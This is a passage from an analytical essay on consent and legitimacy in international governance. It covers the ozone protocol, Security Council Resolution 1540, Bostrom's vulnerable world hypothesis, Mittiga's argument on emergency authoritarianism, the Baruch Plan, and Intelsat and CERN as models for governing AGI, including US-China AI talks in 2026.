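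Samantha Besson disputes the premise in *Law Beyond the State*, arguing that the supposed erosion of consent lies mostly at the edges of international law, in soft law and in unilateral decisions by powerful states. Krisch's findings fit this description quite well. The disagreement is largely over whether the important decisions now happen at those edges.

### Is consent to a procedure still consent?

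Defenders of both the adjustment and the resolution can say that states agreed in advance. Every party to the ozone protocol had ratified Article 2(9), and every member of the UN had accepted Article 25 of the Charter. People often bind themselves this way. A club member who accepts that the committee may raise the subscription can't complain that she didn't consent to an increase.

The scope of such agreement depends on what the procedure covers. A patient may agree to let a surgeon remove more tissue if a tumour turns out to be larger than the scan suggested, but that does not permit an unrelated operation. The parties to the ozone protocol knew which chemicals an adjustment could affect, what kind of change it could make, and that expert assessments would come first. They kept the right to refuse controls on new chemicals.

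The Charter's terms are much wider. States agreed that the Council could respond to threats to peace, and left it to decide what counts as a threat. France relied on this when it said that the Council drew its legitimacy to act from the Charter. But for half a century the Council had used this power to respond to particular crises, and states that joined in those years had little reason to expect general legislation. Algeria and Pakistan both denied that the power extended to such legislation, so on their reading members had not consented in advance to a measure like Resolution 1540.

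The two arrangements also give the states they bind very different degrees of say in the decision. Every party to the ozone protocol can vote on an adjustment, and neither rich nor poor countries can impose one on the other group. On Resolution 1540, most states could only make a short speech, while the Council's five permanent members could veto any text that went against their interests.

The ozone protocol is also easier to leave than the UN. A party can withdraw on a year's notice once it has spent four years under the controls, though it then faces the trade restrictions. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and joining the UN was hardly optional for a country that gained independence after 1945.

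Both arrangements are weak on parliamentary consent, because national parliaments agreed to an earlier text. In 2006 an American appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce as law a later decision by the ozone parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It reasoned in part that letting an international meeting make such law would raise constitutional problems. Brazil raised the same worry about national congresses in 2004, although the American case did not concern an adjustment.

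States can reasonably be said to have consented to an ozone adjustment. This keeps the same concept of consent and almost the same standard, since states had long been able to agree to a limited procedure as well as to a particular rule. The negotiators' invention was an institutional way to change the treaty's numbers within a year. But to say that all 191 UN members consented to Resolution 1540, one must hold that joining the UN means agreeing to whatever the Security Council later decides to call a threat, and by that standard almost no Council order could lack consent. A better defence of the resolution is to concede that most states did not consent and argue that the danger was grave, that one careless state could defeat everyone else's precautions, and that a treaty would have come too late.

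## The argument from emergency: Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The states that backed Resolution 1540 were responding to a known danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would follow if a future invention created a much worse one. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

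Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but it could not explain its reasons publicly, and some of the expelled students would work them out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments that had lost a few cities might confiscate glass and batteries and execute anyone who kept them.

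### The hypothesis and its two remedies

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. The default condition is the present world order, which has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every serious crime. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states have very varied motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

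Such a world could be vulnerable in four ways. In Type 1, as with the glass-and-battery bomb, individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation, as when either of two nuclear states could destroy the other's arsenal by striking first. In Type 2b, many actors each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Type 0 is an accident that even well-coordinated people would fail to foresee. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

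Bostrom considers four ways of stabilising a vulnerable world and finds limited promise in two of them. A complete halt to technological development would require almost all invention to stop everywhere, though he favours holding back especially dangerous work, such as laser uranium enrichment. Changing people's motives would not help much against Type-1 threats either. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands. Halving their number reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within the range of uncertainty, the chance of disaster falls by about 10 percentage points when that range spans three orders of magnitude, and by about 5 when it spans six.

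The remaining two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing within states and effective global governance between them. Policing deals mainly with Type 1 and does little about Type 2a, where the danger comes from states themselves. Bostrom notes that stronger domestic control may have made past wars bloodier. Global governance could restrain states and compel reluctant ones to police their citizens. Someone who accepts the hypothesis because of arms races therefore has a reason to support global governance, but not yet one to support mass surveillance.

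### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He calculates that governments could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices and does not account for the harm from abuse of the system.

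Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, expose people with unpopular beliefs, and make everyone more guarded. He adds that a world government captured by a harmful ideology or a special interest might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In his view, a surveillance system kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if nobody intended to use it. He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, but leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

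Bostrom still thinks waiting may be a mistake. A blogger might turn a newly published laboratory result into instructions for mass murder within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build and an international agreement could take decades. One answer is to build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused.

Bostrom hardly discusses who would have the right to authorise any of this. In a note, he suggests that 100 randomly chosen citizens could vote on whether suspicious footage needs further investigation, but they would not vote on whether the system should exist. He says that the capacity for global governance he has in mind need not work through "only fully legitimate means". In theory, one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. A state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be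 a "delinquent" member of the international community. He accepts that some people might see a world government as less legitimate, which concerns legitimacy in the descriptive sense, but he does not say what would give it, or the superpower, the right to rule.

This omission is less damaging than it would be in a manifesto, because the argument is conditional throughout. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, it gives one reason for surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against others that he does not assess. He also does not estimate how much surveillance would reduce the risk of devastation or raise the risk of tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis has a one-in-five chance of proving true this century, and that worldwide surveillance would prevent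 half of the resulting disasters. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of devastation by ten percentage points. If it raised the risk of an equally terrible and lasting tyranny by more than ten points, the world would be worse off.

### Safety before democracy

The political theorist Ross Mittiga addresses the question of right more directly in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), arguing that legitimacy has two levels. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to secure its citizens' safety, including food, water and protection from avoidable catastrophe. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways that its citizens can accept, which today usually means democracy and individual rights. The two normally go together, but they may conflict in an emergency, and he holds that safety should then take priority. He intends this as a warning about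 what delay may eventually justify, and does not endorse authoritarianism.

His argument can be set out in five premises:

1. No government is legitimate unless it can keep its people safe, now and in the future.
2. The other requirements of legitimacy, including democracy and individual rights, vary with time, culture and circumstances.
3. In some emergencies, a government cannot both meet those other requirements and keep its people safe.
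4. When the two conflict, safety takes priority, because democracy and rights cannot last without it.
5. Climate change is such an emergency, or may soon become one.

It follows that legitimacy may permit, or even require, authoritarian power to deal with climate change. Mittiga's examples include restrictions on eating meat, censorship of climate denial, and institutions that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax.

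The first premise is plausible if it means that a government must make a serious effort to protect people. Mittiga makes the stronger claim that a government that cannot protect its citizens is not legitimate. By that test, a low-lying island state that emits almost nothing could lose its legitimacy because of other countries' emissions. And if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, no existing government could protect its people from a black ball, so none would be legitimate, and the test would give no reason to prefer an authoritarian government.

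Mittiga relies on history for the second premise. Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century royalist, thought that kings ruled legitimately because they descended from Adam, and few people before the social contract theorists asked whether states had their subjects' consent. This shows that beliefs about legitimacy have changed, but not that they were all equally sound, since people once accepted slavery too. The argument could do without this premise, because an emergency may justify overriding even a right that everyone always has. But a government that overrides a right people still hold owes them an explanation and perhaps compensation, whereas it would owe them nothing if the right had ceased to apply.

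The third premise depends on facts about how governments perform. Mittiga notes that voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax and that protesters in France opposed higher fuel taxes. But voters who reject one tax have not rejected every climate policy, and a government could return with a fairer or cheaper proposal. He treats whether democracies or autocracies are more effective as an empirical question outside his argument, and mentions some evidence that more deliberative democracies do better on the environment. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* goes further and uses his own terms against him, arguing that modern Western states are not really democratic and that their lack of contingent legitimacy explains their failure to act on the climate. That is hard to prove, since many other things could explain the failure, but it shows that the evidence fits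 more than one diagnosis.

The fourth premise is the philosophical core of the argument. Mittiga borrows from Aristotle the idea that people must live before they can live well. People must be alive to vote, but when one thing is necessary for another, a small gain in the first does not always outweigh a loss of the second. People must also be alive to visit their friends, yet they accept the risk of driving to see them. Safety comes in degrees, so the premise is convincing when society is close to collapse and much weaker when cancelling an election would make society only slightly safer.

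Mittiga limits the premise in a similar way, holding that authoritarian measures are legitimate only if they are necessary to meet a serious and credible threat to citizens and the government is not itself the source of that threat. He applies this to Chile in 2019, when police violence against students protesting over metro fares led to much larger protests and the government responded with martial law and curfews. Those measures were not legitimate, because the government was causing the danger and had peaceful alternatives. The example also shows that rights matter to safety, since citizens who cannot protest or vote have little protection if their government becomes the threat.

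The fifth premise raises a difficulty about duration, because a war or an epidemic usually ends, but climate change may threaten people for generations. Mittiga expects it to alter the standards of legitimacy more permanently, for instance by requiring governments to represent future generations or follow the best available evidence. He even imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" that could strike down legislation. Such changes may be desirable, but the priority of safety in an emergency cannot justify them on its own. They are constitutional reforms that a society could adopt through its ordinary procedures.

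According to Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, the political theorist Nomi Lazar and the political scientist Jeremy Wallace reject authoritarian emergency powers over climate altogether, partly on the grounds that such powers are inherently dangerous. Most defenders of emergency powers would agree that they are dangerous, but the two sides disagree about whether refusing them could ever be more dangerous.

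Even if all five premises hold, the argument applies only to a government and its own citizens. It does not establish that a superpower has the right to impose a stabilisation scheme on other countries, whose people never entrusted it with their safety. Bostrom's global remedy would need a further argument for that right.

### Who defines the danger?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that an unrepresentative group shaped the main ideas of existential risk studies, the field concerned with human extinction and comparable disasters. The field's founding approach combined three views: that humans should explore becoming "posthuman", that total well-being should be as large as possible, and that effects on the very distant future can outweigh those on people alive now. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad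 family of theories that includes the second view. Under the field's original definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

This objection has less force against the vulnerable world paper, which sets its threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the population. People can want to avoid that without having an opinion about posthumans. But someone must still decide which risks are worth taking, and on the question of who that should be, Cremer and Kemp have the better case. They note that surveillance systems are often controlled by the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that create the dangers. They also object that scholars too quickly dismiss the option of halting a dangerous technology, an option that campaigners for a ban on superintelligence later took up. They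 cite a 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on weather as a weapon.

They call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position, since he reaches no overall verdict. But he does write, in the summary of policy implications at the start of his paper, that a general defence against such inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". A minister could easily quote those words without the condition attached to them.

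Cremer and Kemp want diverse groups of citizens to deliberate on proposals for reducing risk. They argue that such groups judge difficult questions better than small elites, and that voters who would suffer under an extreme measure are likely to restrain it. They base the first claim partly on mathematical and computer models, which may not describe real politics well. Deliberation is also too slow for a threat that develops in hours, though citizens could largely address this by deciding in advance what officials may do in such an emergency.

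### What becomes of emergency powers

Governments' record with such powers gives reason for caution. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, summarises Kemp's warning that politicians tend to reach for more power in a crisis. He and Cremer give the example of the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which broadly underpins its present surveillance network. The threat of nuclear war also led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for severity. This correlation is suggestive, but governments may also use more provisions when a disaster is already going badly for reasons the study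 did not capture.

Examples of abuse do not show how often such powers outlast the crisis. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen compared six cases involving the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization and the European Union. In some cases the new powers became a normal part of the organisation's authority, and in others a backlash reversed or contained them. He concluded that the outcome depended largely on whether supporters could justify the powers as proportionate or critics could show that they were not.

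During the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new respiratory disease, the WHO advised travellers to avoid Toronto, over Canada's protests and without a rule that expressly allowed such advice. In 2005 its member states gave it a similar power permanently by revising the International Health Regulations to let its director-general declare an international emergency and issue temporary recommendations. They limited this power by requiring the director-general to consult an expert committee and by making the recommendations expire after three months unless renewed.

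The Security Council's list of suspected terrorists met more resistance. After 2001 the Council greatly expanded a sanctions regime under which states froze the assets of listed people, who could not appeal to an independent body. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European regulation carrying out the sanctions as it applied to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because it violated his basic rights. The Council kept the list but created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal, and strengthened the office in 2011. The court had this influence because the Council relied on European authorities to freeze the money, whereas a superpower that ran its own surveillance system would not depend on anyone in that way.

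### Limits on emergency power when the danger is permanent

One common safeguard is to have one body declare the emergency and another use the powers. Mittiga notes that in the Roman Republic, the Senate regularly assessed dictatorial powers and decided whether to renew them. The Justice Gap, a British law magazine, points out that the British government, by contrast, can declare a state of emergency on its own authority. A separate declaration still helps if the danger is permanent, but it may happen only once, and legislators who have approved the powers then have no further role unless the law requires the matter to return to them.

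Time limits end emergency powers that officials might otherwise keep out of habit after a short crisis. In a permanent crisis, every renewal has the same justification as the last, so renewal can become routine, as it did for the committee for Resolution 1540. A limit is still useful if the powers lapse unless the legislature votes to keep them, because supporters must then win a majority each time. It is much weaker if the executive can renew the powers alone. The Justice Gap warns that a cynical British government could reissue emergency regulations every seven days even after Parliament had voted them down.

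Review by courts and legislatures can continue indefinitely, so a permanent danger does not rule it out in principle. But Bostrom's scheme would make it difficult in practice. Some threats are too dangerous to describe in public, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a measure was needed. The judges and legislators reviewing the system would also wear tags. They could not easily hold officials to account if those officials could listen to their private discussions, so they would need protection from the system.

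Mittiga's other conditions can also apply to a permanent danger. He suggests that emergency measures should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. For biological weapons, these conditions would favour some of Bostrom's more limited proposals over freedom tags, at least at first. Governments could require background checks in certain laboratories, or have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Ordinary legislation could do most of this.

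Restoration is the condition that fails completely, because emergency powers are supposed to protect the normal order until it can resume, and it cannot resume if the danger never ends. Bostrom says the world would remain permanently vulnerable unless someone invents an affordable defence or technology is lost. Emergency measures would then become a lasting system of government. A lack of time may excuse officials for not asking people during the first days or months, but not for decades.

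## Joint international projects: the Baruch Plan, and Intelsat as a model for AGI

A government that accepts Bostrom's argument for global governance still has to persuade other governments to join it. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States, which alone had atomic bombs, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. The plan failed within the year. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a satellite consortium that succeeded. Some researchers now propose it as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

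### The American offer of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states, the eleven then on the Security Council plus Canada. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. The committee relied on consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, finished in March, assumed that inspections alone could not keep atomic energy under control. It therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the raw materials for atomic energy and carry out every activity with a military use (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). States could still run power stations and do peaceful research with fuel and a licence from the authority.

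The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no side would hold all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its materials and facilities in stages, and would not stop its own atomic work before the authority existed. The report relied partly on the hope that producers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that made it useless for bombs. Other scientists called this impractical soon after the report became public, and it has not proved practical since. The report also depended on Soviet goodwill, since enforcement was to rest on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its history of the episode.

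President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan, and let him change it. On 14 June, Baruch told the commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005, for the Carnegie Endowment). His version left mining and refining largely to private companies. It threatened violators with swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could protect itself or a friend. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable.

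Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could be sure what the Soviet Union was building.

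In December the American plan won ten of the commission's twelve votes. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as an effective veto, because a scheme to control atomic energy was pointless without the Soviet Union. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN commission had been disbanded by 1952. The forum essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer's group had imagined.

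### How much the veto mattered

Baruch made the veto the centre of his campaign, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that it was strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the other signatories could respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all criticised Baruch's insistence on the point at the time. Baruch had told the American public how important the veto was, which left him little room to compromise on it.

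Distrust explains much more of the Baruch Plan's failure than the dispute over voting rules does. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet territory because inspectors could have located the plants that an enemy would want to destroy. An inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have alarmed Moscow, whatever the voting rules. Many American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

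The order of the steps made the distrust worse. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

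Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. They think better policymaking would not have been enough, and that success would have required something like a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. Their evidence is thinner on the Soviet side, where historians have had less to work with. But it gives fairly firm support to the view that Stalin would very probably have refused even without the demand about the veto, although dropping that demand would have removed a good Soviet argument.

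It was nevertheless reasonable for the Soviet Union to care about the veto. The United States and its friends dominated the UN, and D. V. Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have been submitting to a forum where it could expect to lose. The Soviet Union is therefore a poor example of the holdout that Guzman complains about, since it would have taken most of the early risk.

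Some Americans and Britons were prepared to do without real Soviet agreement. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. A signature obtained that way would have been void under the rule that states later wrote into the Vienna Convention. It would also have been worthless in practice, because the plan's international authority would have needed Soviet cooperation every day.

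If the Soviet Union had freely accepted the plan, it would have created a new institution and changed the standard for state consent. A great power would have agreed once, at the start, and then been unable to refuse enforcement. The parties to the ozone protocol accept a similar arrangement by letting a majority tighten limits, but tightening limits on refrigerants does not carry the threat of atomic attack.

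### How Intelsat shared out its votes

The founders of Intelsat avoided the Soviet problem by leaving the Soviet Union out. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). President Kennedy announced a global satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech that proposed the moon landing, because he wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. In August 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three of its fifteen directors appointed by the president, and told it to work with other nations. The United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964.

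The United States had several aims for an international satellite system, including speed. The quickest approach would probably have been to let the telephone company AT&T build its own system. But AT&T favoured satellites that needed expensive ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The government chose a joint project partly to reach people whom a private monopoly would have ignored.

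Intelsat's members put up capital and paid for the service they used. They received satellite links, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Their votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which inflated the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, which left about 31.4 per cent for the Europeans.

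Later entrants could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room. The United States was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, so the other members could never outvote it, however many countries joined. Cutting its original 60.1 per cent share by 17 per cent gives 49.9 per cent, so either the guarantee made up the difference or one of these figures is slightly off.

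The United States could not decide everything alone, though. For the governing committee to approve a launch contract in 1964, it needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 72.6 per cent in total. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia together held 68.6 per cent, so they also needed the support of Europeans with at least 4 per cent. If sixty days passed without agreement, the extra requirement for contracts, launches and budgets fell to 8.5 points, and the four non-European founders had exactly the 68.6 per cent they then needed. The Europeans, if united, could therefore delay a contract that the United States supported for two months, but they could not block it unless Canada, Japan or Australia joined them. If the United States opposed the contract, the other founders could not approve it, because together they held only 39.9 per cent.

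The committee in fact made most decisions unanimously, as the ozone parties later did, and in both cases a weak member's vote in favour is hard to interpret. But the founders had also promised to renegotiate, and the interim agreements required a report on permanent arrangements followed by a conference, which opened in February 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, gave each member state one vote in a new assembly, and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

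That last change was a form of accountability. COMSAT had managed the network while also casting the American vote, and the other members disliked this enough to end it. Ending it took them until fifteen years after the founding, and in that time COMSAT placed the contracts and the network reached every continent.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought draws several lessons for an international AGI project. A few allies could found it under interim agreements and leave the hardest disputes for later. Weighted votes would let the United States keep primary control, and supermajority requirements would give its allies some influence. The founders could have full access to the technology, and countries that joined later could have more limited access. Forethought argues that this version is unusually feasible, partly because the United States might accept it, but does not claim that a joint AGI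 project is desirable.

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that had a legal or de facto monopoly on developing AGI and that kept the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes, and nobody could train frontier models outside it. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, describes the proposal as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications.

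Intelsat's history strongly supports the argument for speed. It went from an act of Congress to a signed international agreement in two years, and from Kennedy's speech to global coverage in eight. Having few founders saved time, but this was partly because of who was excluded. Within a month of the 1962 act, American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, because they feared Soviet delay and expected developing countries to want one vote per state. Excluding those countries therefore changed the agreement itself, as well as speeding it up.

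Forethought expects that international governance would make American AGI development more legitimate in the eyes of allies and other nations. This is legitimacy only in the descriptive sense, and the founders would still need to justify their right to decide. Forethought also recommends sharing the benefits widely, including with countries that never join, so that members do not become overwhelmingly dominant. It presents this as a way to reduce inequality and keep the peace, and does not make non-members' agreement a condition for starting.

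Countries that join late get a better deal under the Intelsat model. The interim agreements promised that the permanent ones would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, and that all parties could help decide policy. The promise was credible because everybody expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States controlled the early decisions and accepted less influence later.

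With AGI the lead might grow. If AI systems help to build their successors, a project slightly ahead in one year could be far ahead by the date set for renegotiation, and its largest member would have little reason to give anything up. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to make the trade in that case. The appeal of an interim agreement depends on whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments against one that had gained a decisive advantage, which Forethought leaves open. Zaidi and Dafoe also worry that AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau, whereas extra nuclear weapons bring a state little once it can survive an attack and retaliate.

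The United States, however, also depends on its allies. Making advanced chips requires factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so both have bargaining power that most countries lack.

### CERN for AI

The best-known alternative is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The term can mean anything from shared computers for academic researchers to a single laboratory that would build the most advanced systems. At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing council and contributes according to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

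Small states would find those rules easier to accept than Intelsat's, and the rules did not make CERN slow. Twelve states signed the convention in 1953, it took effect the next year, and the first accelerator was running in 1957. This suggests that a project can start quickly without giving its strongest member control. However, CERN's founders were neighbours with similar interests, none of them had a commanding lead, and nobody expected to grow rich from the discoveries. The United States would give up far more by accepting one vote among many in an AGI project than CERN's founders did.

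CERN's openness would also be difficult to copy. A country outside CERN can read the results, so it loses little by staying out. But publishing an AI system that could help people make biological weapons would be reckless. A CERN for AI that kept its most important results secret would be closer to Intelsat with equal votes, and outsiders would have much more reason to object to it.

### The United Nations and the two leading powers

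In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which involves building anything together. The panel has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

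All 193 member states can take part in the UN dialogue, including those that would join an AGI project late or never. That gives it more input legitimacy than any arrangement among allies. The trade-off is that neither the dialogue nor the panel can bind a state or stop a company, and the panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. The panel started despite the American objection because it requires nothing of the United States that would need American consent.

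The other effort involves only the United States and China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a meeting by November. The Trump administration says "super intelligence" where others say AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept "artificial intelligence" in its own statement.

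On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's state news agency, quoted in the same report, said more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also relies on what Bessent told CNBC after his return.

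By the end of November, the dialogue had publicly produced a planned channel and a broad understanding about weapons. Neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement named who would staff the channel or described what would follow an alert.

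A working channel would take much preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted in the same article, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

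This is very little compared with the Baruch Plan, but it requires far less trust. Neither side has to open its laboratories or give up a weapon, and either can stop talking at any time. It also includes the one rival that an Intelsat among allies would exclude, which matters a great deal if a single uncontrolled system anywhere could endanger everyone. Other countries have no part in it. They did not choose the two governments to represent them, and they have no forum in which to ask what was in an alert or why nobody sent one.

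### Acting first and seeking approval later

MacAskill's proposal and the Intelsat model both suggest that a small group may begin without the rest of the world and earn its legitimacy afterwards. The argument is that if governments wait until everyone agrees, a private company or a single state may build AGI in the meantime without consulting anyone. A project run by a dozen democracies has more claim to speak for people than either of those, even if most of humanity has no part in it yet.

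Intelsat also shows that founders can keep promises. Many developing countries joined, the American share fell, and COMSAT lost its position. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination spread the benefits, because when competition pushed prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. But the arrangement depended on the rich members' support, and they lost interest when the Cold War ended and they no longer needed to impress other countries with cheap satellite links. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

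The large number of later members is weaker evidence of approval than it looks. A country that wanted international satellite links in the late 1960s could join Intelsat on its terms or go without. From 1971 it could also turn to a Soviet system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Joining showed only that a country preferred membership to exclusion, as it would have under a wide range of terms, fair or unfair. The small democracy that could not realistically stay out of the WTO was in the same position. Even the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best deal they could get.

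A country that stayed out of Intelsat had worse telephone connections, but its people were in no danger from the satellites. The United States also needed ground stations on foreign soil and radio frequencies that an international body allocated by one vote per country. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold from an AGI project. If they refused to join, they would give up a share of the benefits and still be in danger if the project lost control of its system. Under MacAskill's monopoly, they also could not build their own.

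The law allows people to approve an act after it has been done. If an agent buys a house in a client's name without permission, the client can ratify the purchase and be bound by it. But the client must know the important facts and be free to refuse, leaving the agent responsible for the purchase. Countries asked to approve an AGI project after it had succeeded might know the facts, but they would have no way to refuse, because the system would already exist and its owners would be more powerful than those countries.

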